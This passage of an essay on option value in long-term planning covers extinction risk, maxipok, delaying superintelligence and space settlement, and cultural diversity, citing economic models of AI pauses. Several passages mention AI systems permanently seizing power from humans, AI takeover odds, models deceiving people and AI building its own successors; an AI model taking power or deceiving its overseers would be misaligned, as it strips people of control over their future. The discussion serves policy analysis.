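The average is −3.75. Good people who found that preventing suffering matters most would decline to settle space, changing the −10 to 0 and raising the average by 2.5. If somebody could also stop the indifferent people, the total gain would be 28.75, so the option provides less than a tenth of the gain from stopping every bad outcome. Later generations can help if we are unsure which moral view is correct, because they may work it out, but not if our worry is that they will not care.

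Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the option value is "probably fairly moderate". They still favour reducing the risk of extinction, mostly for other reasons. They think that future people are much more likely to want what we would want on reflection, or something unrelated, than the exact opposite, and that if humanity died out, another civilization might settle space and do it worse. They also point out that a perfect estimate of the future's expected value would already include the option value, so adding it again would count it twice, as in the forest example.

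### The worst futures

The main objection to the argument is that the option is likely to be missing in the futures where people would most need it. Rozendal sorts future societies by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. Only a society that is both able and motivated has the option. But a society that is powerful, well coordinated and altruistic is unlikely to be heading for a terrible future.

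Oswald-Drummond makes the same objection in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023) and collects earlier versions of it. One is in Lukas Gloor's 2018 piece on priorities for people who think preventing suffering matters most. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, rather than from plans that thoughtful people adopt after years of reflection. Another is in Anthony DiGiovanni's guide to reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni notes that if people settle distant star systems before they have reflected enough, the distances may prevent them from coordinating later. AI systems that permanently took power from humans could also cause such suffering, and humans could not then stop it.

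An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there are three possible futures, and that stopping a future gives it a value of zero.

| Future | Probability | Value | Chance that later generations stop it | Average gain from stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat bad | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Terrible | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The future is worth 0.24 on average without the option, and the option adds 0.03. If later generations could always stop a bad future, the option would add 0.26, of which 0.20 would come from stopping the terrible one. If they became perfect at stopping only the somewhat bad future, the option would add just 0.03 more than it does now. Work today that lowered the probability of the terrible future from 0.20 to 0.17, and raised that of the good one by the same amount, would add 0.06.

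Oswald-Drummond reaches a similar practical conclusion, that some effort should go into preventing the worst futures in advance because later generations may be unable to prevent them, but adds that this is no reason to consider increasing the risk of extinction.

People could also misuse the option. William MacAskill, another philosopher, wrote in 2014 that if humanity continues to exist, it can always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, shrink its population. Rozendal replies that a small group might then end humanity even when the future looked excellent. In the example, a 6 percent chance of this happening in the good future would lower the expected value by 0.03, which cancels the option's whole benefit. The value of leaving a choice to someone else can therefore be negative, unlike quasi-option value for a single planner. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think their own narrow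 option is very unlikely to do harm, because people who refuse for altruistic reasons to settle space would be unlikely to do so exactly when settlement would be good. Their argument does not cover a group that acts out of hatred or ambition.

The objection is convincing for futures in which hostile or indifferent rulers hold permanent power, but weaker for harm that decent people cause without realising it. A well-meaning society might run millions of machines for decades before discovering that they suffer, and then switch them off. Its future would have been bad until then, but it would be able and motivated to change course. Rozendal accepts that the option could help in "fringe cases", but nobody knows how common cases like this one would be.

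Historical evidence is mixed on whether later generations make better choices. After practising slavery for thousands of years, people legally abolished it in country after country. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average life on a factory farm is probably worse than no life at all, and they report that meat consumption per person has been rising for more than 50 years. More knowledge and wealth have not been enough to end that harm, perhaps because most of it comes from indifference.

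### Changing course without stopping

Gloor disputes the claim that a small credence, perhaps 1 to 20 percent, in moral views that put creating good things first is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. Gloor still accepts that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, and becomes highly relevant once those credences are reasonably large.

Gloor gives several reasons for this. Some risk of great suffering would remain even after long reflection, and later generations could reduce it. They will also know more about the world, and might discover that failing to act would allow more suffering than acting would cause. Finally, if many people come to believe in creating good things, they will probably create more of them, so by the standards of that view the future is better than it looks today.

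A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's article replied that its objection concerns the option value of preventing extinction, but its title could lead people to think that keeping options open does not work in general. Later generations could do many things with a bad future besides ending it, such as changing its laws, freeing its victims or putting different people in charge.

Repairing a bad future can be worth far more than stopping it. Suppose that in the example, later generations who would have stopped the somewhat bad future can turn it into the good one instead. The gain is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.18, six times the gain from stopping it. They still can't stop or repair the terrible future, so the objection from the worst futures still applies, but it no longer shows that the option is worth little overall. Brauner and Grosse-Holz exclude this wider kind of option value from their 0.07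 because they had already allowed for it elsewhere in their estimate of the future's value.

The more later generations can do, the more depends on what they want. Another reader warned that even thoughtful people in full control might accept enormous suffering for some great good, or severely punish outsiders and dissenters. This reader thought the argument works best for a person keeping their own options open, since humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what that person would. Someone who wants later generations to repair bad futures therefore has a reason to care about those generations' values and institutions, as well as whether they exist.

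### Between a worthless future and a perfect one

Maxipok leaves out differences among the futures that avoid catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this would make sense if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an idea they call Dichotomy. Improving the future would then mean moving probability from the worthless group to the valuable one. Bostrom has made the related point that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

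MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The letter x marks the action, and b marks the baseline in which we waste the time or money instead. The action is worth

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The term before the plus sign is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the term after it is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok counts only the first term.

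In one of their examples, terrorists may soon have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable. If a future without the world government is worth 1, forming it gains 0.01 from greater safety and loses 0.05 from a worse future, a net loss of 0.04. It would still be the right choice under maxipok. With a 5 percent loss in value, the world government would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 percent. The example depends on an estimate of that loss, which is harder to make than an estimate of the risk of an attack.

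MacAskill and Assadi consider several arguments for Dichotomy, including that any reasonably good civilization will gradually improve until it is close to the best possible. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Free societies might also fail to work out what is good, or might put their own interests first.

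Another argument is that goodness has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. A world of a hundred billion free, healthy and happy people already seems close to as good as a future could be, and few people would risk it for a small chance of something better. But MacAskill and Assadi think badness has no similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems, so even a tiny chance of filling them with suffering could outweigh a utopia whose value is capped. Someone who thinks goodness is limited might then have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad on average, the opposite of what maxipok assumes.

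The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make a future that falls short of it nearly worthless by comparison. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, people's perception of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure behaves similarly. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this argument, which is reasonable because surveys of human experience are weak evidence about what future minds could feel.

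Even if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, different groups may divide the resources among themselves. If groups that use them in the best way control 30 percent of the star systems, the future will have about 30 percent of its possible value. MacAskill and Assadi add that we should be uncertain about all these questions, and that averaging over many theories tends to place some futures between worthless and near-best. They admit that this averaging argument is too hasty if the theories that support Dichotomy also imply much higher stakes.

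Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of their article, raised some good objections. One observed that if a vast number of groups divided up space, their differences would largely average out. The total value would then be hard to influence, so the most important thing would be to survive until the division. The argument from divided resources is therefore strongest if there are only a few large groups. Another reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the ways humanity could permanently lose the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of their value. Most permanent mistakes would then be existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense, which maxipok already covers.

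The same reader noted that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. Maxipok also has a political advantage. According to a further comment, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent.

Another case for maxipok does not need Dichotomy. *Beyond Maxipok* explains that extinction is permanent, so its long-term effects are predictable, whereas most other effects of our actions may fade before the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some other changes could last just as long, for instance if advanced AI enforced a constitution indefinitely. They think such a lock-in, a state that is practically impossible to change, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They would replace maxipok with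 a wider concern for any event in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent.

This matters for the option-value argument because survival is only one part of the option's value. As in the forest example, the gain is a product, in this case the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the chance that later generations then choose well and by what is at stake when they do. Even if the whole of Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe were a chance of extinction, removing it would raise the product by only a fifth. If later generations had a 1 in 3 chance of choosing well, raising that chance to 2 in 3 would double the product. But astronomers know how to search for asteroids and can count the ones they find, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a law or a school will make people wiser in three hundred years.

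## Delaying decisions that cannot be undone

Some decisions made now would bind later generations, however wise those generations became. Long-run planners worry most about two. One is whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The other is who may settle other planets and star systems, and on what terms. Both could be impossible to reverse, so some people want to delay them, giving up any benefits of acting sooner to keep the option of deciding later.

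As in the forest example, delay is useful only if somebody learns something that could change the decision and still has the power to make it. A ten-year moratorium on a technology would be wasted if the law also stopped researchers from studying it, if governments planned to build it regardless of what they found, or if another country built it in the third year.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pausing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to much effect, so studying such dangers in them would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

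If that is right, some of the information comes only from building the technology, as with the offshore oil field. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning by doing, which risks scaling up something dangerous, and learning by waiting, which postpones the gains. The firm in their model may know more than the regulator, and may gain more or lose less than society does. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The limit caps how far the technology may advance by each date, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. If the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, society is no worse off on average. The speed limit is also the only policy achieving this worst-case result that the regulator would still want to enforce later.

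### Adopting a technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot return to the old technology. Every year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy in this model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt more slowly.

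A simplified version shows why. Let μ be the probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ the chance per year that a dangerous technology causes the disaster. The disaster would do damage of d a year for ever, growing at rate g along with the technology, and the planner discounts the future at rate ρ. Using the technology in one sector for another year is worthwhile if that year's gain, b, satisfies

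b > μλd/(ρ − g).

Suppose μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 10 percent and b is 1. Quiet years then lower μ to about 8 percent after 10 years and 3 percent after 20 years.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Damage per year | Wait before adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1 | none |
| 5% | 2% | 2 | 3.5 years |
| 5% | 3% | 2 | 8 years |
| 3% | 2% | 2 | 16 years |

The planner adopts the technology at once in sectors where a disaster would do little damage, and later in the others. Lowering the discount rate by two percentage points more than quadruples the wait, because the permanent damage counts for more.

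The lesson is harder to apply to AI. In this model, the planner learns as time passes, because evidence that a technology is dangerous would arrive at a steady rate even if hardly anyone used it. If the danger appears only once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, ten years without incident with weaker systems provide little evidence about stronger ones.

### Pausing all science for a year

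Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether the world would gain by pausing science for a year. Science makes people richer and healthier, but discoveries in biology may soon let small groups design pandemics. Clancy calls the dangerous period that would then begin "the time of perils." A one-year pause would delay its start by a year. The period ends when something such as transformative AI changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply. In the model, the chance of this happening is about 2 percent each year.

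If the pandemics could kill many people but not end civilization, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the extra deaths stay below roughly 0.15 percent of the population a year. The forecasts Clancy uses are well below that. Extinction changes the calculation. Let A be the gain in income and health from one more year of science, x the annual chance of extinction during the time of perils, p the chance that the period lasts another year, and F the value of everything after it. Continuing with science is better than pausing if

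A > x × F × (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − x)).

The final fraction is the chance that humanity would otherwise get through the time of perils. It is close to 1 here, so the pause becomes worthwhile once F exceeds roughly A/x.

Clancy took x from a tournament in which 170 people debated such risks, many of them for dozens of hours. Half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were experts on the subject. The superforecasters' predictions imply an annual extinction risk of 1 in 625,000, and the experts' imply 1 in 4,375. To justify a pause, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years of the present world's total wellbeing if the superforecasters are right, or 95 years if the experts are. A simpler model of health raises these thresholds to about 91,000 and 472 years. The first pair of thresholds implies that a year of science is worth 8 to 11 days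 of the world's wellbeing, so even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh it.

Clancy estimates the value of the future for a world with a constant population and income growing at 1 percent a year. The table shows this value at several discount rates and compares it with the thresholds of 19,000 and 95.

| Discount rate | Value of the future, in years of present wellbeing | Superforecasters' risk | Experts' risk |
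|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 22,000 | pause | pause |
| 0.2% | 1,750 | continue | pause |
| 1.1% | 130 | continue | pause |
| 2% | 62 | continue | continue |

American government guidance in 2023 used a discount rate of 1.1 percent for the most distant effects, and an earlier study of the returns to research used 0.2 percent. At respectable rates like these, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on whose forecast is used. It also depends on how large the future could be. Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth more than a million years of present wellbeing, which would favour a pause on either forecast.

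In this model, a pause helps only because humanity spends one year less in danger before something else ends the danger. Nobody learns anything during the pause, so the model measures the value of postponing a risk and includes no option value. If scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge, a pause postpones nothing and science is always worth continuing. Science could also make the dangerous period safer, but Clancy calculates that a programme that sped up science by a year would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2 percent to break even on extinction. By comparison, a typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality by about 0.26 percent.

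### What a planner would pay to remove the risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for the rapid growth that AI could bring, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk. They find that the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low. They also find that if the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to build the AI at all, unless the planner's satisfaction rises without limit as consumption rises.

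A calculation with invented inputs shows why the limit matters. Let c be consumption relative to today's, and suppose a year of life now is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Satisfaction might approach a ceiling, as in 7 − 1/c, or rise without limit, as in 6 + ln c.

| | With a ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest extinction risk worth taking to multiply consumption by 1,000 | 14% | 54% |
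| Share of today's consumption worth giving up for ever to remove an immediate 1% risk | 6% | 6% |
| The same for a 10% risk | 38% | 45% |

The two planners would pay similar amounts for safety but disagree sharply about the gamble, because the first would gain little from a thousandfold increase in wealth. Researchers cannot settle by survey which planner is right, because only a few billionaires have consumed a thousand times today's average for long enough to report on it. The discount rate matters most when the danger is distant. If the 10 percent risk lay fifty years ahead, the 45 percent in the last row would fall to about 30 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, and to 5 percent at a rate of 5 percent.

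The discount rate may depend on the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that a family line can replace members who die, but cannot insure itself against the death of everyone. If its size stays constant and it has no other reason for impatience, its discount rate equals the annual risk of extinction. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a future as good as the present is worth about 1,000 years of present wellbeing, and at 1 percent it is worth about 100. Preventing one catastrophe is therefore worth a tenth as much in the more dangerous world, because another will probably follow. Permanently lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, however, would make the future ten times more valuable, so delay is worth most if it leads to a lasting reduction in risk.

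### People who would die during the wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure ageing and most diseases. The average person has about 40 years left without it. Bostrom assumes that with it people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

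That threshold depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-first century as highly as next year. If m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, the threshold with a discount rate of ρ is

1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ).

In Bostrom's model, a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 97 percent to 61 percent, and a rate of 3 percent lowers it to 44 percent. Discounting therefore favours caution in this model but favours going ahead in Clancy's, because Bostrom counts the distant future as a gain from a successful launch, while Clancy counts it as a loss from a catastrophe. Bostrom adds that the effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

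Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk while people wait. In a simple version without discounting, the risk starts at 50 percent and halves at regular intervals.

| Time for the risk to halve | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 years | 2% |
| 2 years | 5.9 years | 7% |
| 5 years | 8.8 years | 15% |
| 10 years | 9.6 years | 26% |
| 20 years | 5.9 years | 41% |
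| 40 years | none | 50% |

The optimal wait is longest when progress in reducing the risk is moderately slow. If progress is fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, too many people die before the risk falls much. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

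Another version adds safety tests, which brings the model closer to a true option. The developers initially consider risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Ignoring any improvement between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate to about 20 percent, and one failure would raise it to about 80 percent. Developers who act on the results launch safe systems sooner and hold dangerous ones back longer than they would with any fixed launch date.

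The 97 percent figure is a weak basis for policy. A calculation of average life expectancy treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so the rest can live for 1,400 years, and most people would find the second monstrous. Bostrom advises readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers. People's interests also differ, since the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, while people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

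Counting future generations can lengthen the best delay from years to millions of years. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify postponing space settlement by more than 10 million years. Delay loses very little on this view, because the resources of space will last for billions of years.

Some people question how much would be lost if AI replaced humanity, since AI successors might have rich lives and good aims, and realise much of the value that humans would have. Suppose a delay loses 1 percent of the future's value but cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10 percent to 5. If the AI's future would be worthless, the delay gains about five times as much value as it loses. If the AI's future would be worth 80 percent as much as a human one, the gain only equals the loss. The AI researcher Paul Christiano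 argued in 2018 that philosophers should study which AI systems would make good successors. Until someone can answer that question, an estimate of 80 percent is no more defensible than zero, and a negative figure is also possible if the AI caused suffering.

### The price of time in 2026

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might become able to build their own successors. They thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development (quoted in a sceptical blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). Having that option requires giving up less than using it. Governments could work out how to check that companies in other countries had stopped before deciding whether anyone should stop. The blogger remarked that a pause would suit a company whose revenue would continue,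 and Scientific American reported that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation to slow development but rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. One proposal would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay had helped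 staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Both are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, instead want a permanent ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams' *As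 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). A ban also has option value if a later Congress can repeal it.

How much a month of delay improves safety depends on how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a company that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1 percent and reach every milestone no more than 12 months late. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. To stay under the ceiling, researchers would have to halve the final model's danger 5.8 times. Even if they use all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadlines.

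Gan's plan is to do safety research first and then repeat the original development path. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote much of the rest to safety. Even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. These results depend on the accuracy of the AI Futures Project's judgements about the danger, on which Gan based the scenario. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

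The 12-month deadline exists because a rival might use the delay to overtake. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone also has about 12 months before the follower passes it. This doesn't independently confirm the deadline, because the model assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* contains a more optimistic argument. Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting American computing power or research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, it could be possible to delay a decision for longer than the simple picture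 of a race implies and still be able to choose.

### Waiting for decades or centuries

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed a much longer delay. Once humanity has reduced existential risk to a low level, it would spend a long time working out which future is best before doing anything irreversible. Ord and MacAskill call this the long reflection. Even several centuries would be a tiny fraction of the time available for settling space.

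Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a powerful world government could stop everyone from making irreversible changes for so long, and that such a government might never give up its power. The wait could then produce the lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal that societies might only approximate. A longer wait is also more likely to fail. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody breaks the agreement, the agreement has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to be below 0.07 percent. In space, one defector might be enough to cause an irreversible change, because nobody could recall a fleet of fast self-copying probes once it had left.

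Researchers at Forethought, the organisation where MacAskill works, have suggested more modest steps. Governments could set early decisions about advanced AI and space to lapse unless renewed. They could also limit early claims to resources in space, so that whoever arrives first does not keep them for ever. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to claim territory in space, but American law has let companies own the resources they extract there since 2015.

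Antarctica is an encouraging precedent for delaying such decisions. Seven countries claim parts of it, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 neither recognised nor cancelled their claims but barred new ones while it is in force. A later agreement bans mining, and from 2048 the countries that govern Antarctica under the treaty can call for a review of the ban. These arrangements have lasted for decades, though mining there would have been so expensive that countries lost little by waiting. Asteroids and other planets might be far more tempting once robots could mine them cheaply.

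Adner and Levinthal found that many supposed options have no fixed time at which somebody has to decide. Giving a commitment an expiry date sets such a time. But the people in power on that date may be the ones who gained most from the temporary arrangement, and they can renew it.

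## Many cultures or one

Besides delaying a decision, people can let different societies decide differently and compare the results, but only while societies still differ. Robin Hanson, the economist who thinks a long reflection would need a world government, also thinks the world has already lost most of its cultural variety and that civilization may decline because of it.

### Hanson's argument

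Hanson's *Our Big Oops* starts from the idea that culture evolves by natural selection. People copy the habits of those around them. Groups with useful habits grow, while groups with harmful ones shrink or join their neighbours, so habits can stay suited to people's circumstances even if nobody understands why they work. Hanson thinks this requires many separate cultures, heavy penalties for mistakes, slowly changing surroundings and little cultural drift, which is change not steered by selection or by any evolved response to circumstances. He thinks all four conditions have worsened.

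| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, then one dominant elite culture |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and disease | Wealth and peace, so cultures hardly ever die out |
| Surroundings | World population doubles about every 1,000 years | World economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Drift | Peasants resist change | People admire activists who change norms |

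The worry applies to norms that one person cannot change, such as those on marriage, schooling or what the law lets people sell. Only Iran allows people to sell their organs, for example, so other countries have little experience to judge the idea by. Hanson suspects that norms of this kind have been drifting into maladaptation for a long time, and gives falling fertility as the clearest sign. An engineer or a shopkeeper, by contrast, can try a new method alone, and Hanson accepts that technology and business practices are improving at record rates.

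In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Robin Hanson compared societies with companies. He said that most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones, and that managers who try to repair a failing company's culture usually do not succeed. In a later interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he told the podcast host Ivan that more of today's life descends from life in fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rivers, than from life in large open ones. When Ivan asked how big the difference was, Hanson called it substantial but gave no figure.

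Suppose, using invented numbers, that a culture has a 10 percent chance each century of adopting norms that ruin it. Of 100 separate cultures, about ten would fail in a century and their neighbours would take over. A single world culture would have a 10 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, and a 41 percent chance over five centuries. If the 100 cultures all took their norms on family life from the same elite, the risk of total failure would be nearly as high, because the elite's mistakes would be a common-cause failure. As with the portfolio effect, variety makes total failure less likely but does not reduce the average share of people who live under ruinous norms.

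### What the counts rest on

Hanson's counts are rough estimates, not survey results. The figure for 1700 counts each village of about a thousand people, with the land around it, as a separate culture. The world then had roughly 600 million people, so this does give several hundred thousand cultures. But neighbouring villages often shared a language, a religion and inheritance rules. If 100 villages typically made up one culture, there were only about 6,000 cultures.

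The next figure, 100 or 200 national cultures, is close to the number of countries. Hanson cites *Peasants into Frenchmen*, a book on how France turned its separate peasant communities into one nation in the late 1800s, and says that other states did the same, often by force. The last step, to a single elite culture, rests on Hanson's impression that ambitious people worldwide act alike and want him to notice that they do. It is also unclear what to count, since some scholars deny that researchers can treat cultures as distinct units. *A Limited Defense of Demographic Cultures* (2021) disputes that view.

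*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that countries moved further apart on 27 of 40 values between 1981 and 2022. It used survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries and measured how far apart the countries' averages were in each round of the survey. The spread of opinion on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141 percent. The share of people who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

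This divergence is good evidence against a single world culture, but weaker evidence against a single elite culture. The averages cover whole populations, and Jackson and Medvedev cite a finding that education correlates with cultural similarity to the United States. They also found that the divergence slowed over time and that neighbouring countries became more alike. Surveys that start in 1981 can't show how much variety the world had lost by then.

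### Who would be worse off

Hanson projects that the population of the rich world's culture will shrink, innovation will stop, and small, insular religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and the Haredim, will take over within a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish today. If they kept doubling every 20 years, there would be 13 billion of them in 300 years, but doubling every 30 years would produce only about 400 million. A modest change in the birth rate or in the number who leave would therefore change the outcome greatly.

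*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that when a fitter culture replaces a failing one, selection is working as it should. The losses Hanson lists, such as liberal norms and centuries of innovation, are losses by the standards of our own culture. It concludes that the argument reduces to "if our culture goes away, that's bad!" and does not need a theory of evolution. Hanson agreed that this is the idea. He replied that people who liked Roman culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it, and that the theory's purpose is to show such people the threat.

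The critic is right that evolution cannot show which culture deserves to survive. On Hanson's own projection, humanity is already insured, because the Amish and Haredim have stayed separate and would carry on. But a better reason for concern, raised in a comment on the critic's post, is that the fall of such a widespread culture would do widespread damage. People living through the decline would suffer whether or not their successors were admirable.

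In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan is sympathetic to Hanson but finds something circular in his argument. Hanson wants to save parts of our culture from natural selection, but he also blames the decline on our resistance to selection. Ivan also doubts that innovation will stop. Hanson relies on economic models in which a falling population produces fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who built one of them, says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing but doubts it will arrive in time, which looks pessimistic given recent progress in AI.

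### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill's case for variety does not require any culture to die out. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that while people are imperfect there should be different "experiments of living", provided they do not injure others, so that people can find out in practice which ways of life are worth adopting. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) applies the idea to whole societies. One of its proposals is charter cities with their own laws, which could try out different forms of society. MacAskill recognises the paradox that the world may have to lock in a few rules, such as free speech and free movement, to stop one set of values from taking over permanently.

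A simple model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose that societies' outcomes follow a bell curve, that societies develop independently, and that everyone can later copy the best one. The table shows how far above average the best society is expected to be.

| Number of separate societies | Expected result of the best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
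| 10 | 1.54 |
| 200 | 2.75 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 |

Going from 100,000 cultures to 200 loses 1.63 standard deviations, and going from 200 to one loses another 2.75. If Hanson's account is right, the merging of national elites matters more than the earlier loss of village cultures, even though it removed far fewer cultures.

The model assumes that people can tell which society did best. If their measure of success has a correlation of t with what matters, the gain is the figure in the table multiplied by t. With 200 societies and a t of 0.3, the gain falls from 2.75 to about 0.8. If t is negative, copying the apparent winner makes things worse. Natural selection favours societies that grow and survive, and nobody knows how closely growth and survival match how well their members live.

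Mill's experiments also require outsiders to see the results. Ivan notes that unless a new community is very insular, its children will join the dominant culture. Insular communities are therefore the most likely to stay different, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to learn from.

Indy Johar, an architect who works on institutional design, argues in an essay for the Long Now Foundation that planners should preserve humanity's range of possible futures, or "civilizational optionality", and not just the continuity of civilization. An elite could survive for centuries with its technology and archives while every other way of living disappeared. Johar would therefore judge an investment by whether it helps societies absorb shocks and change course, for example by securing the water that billions of people get from the Himalayas.

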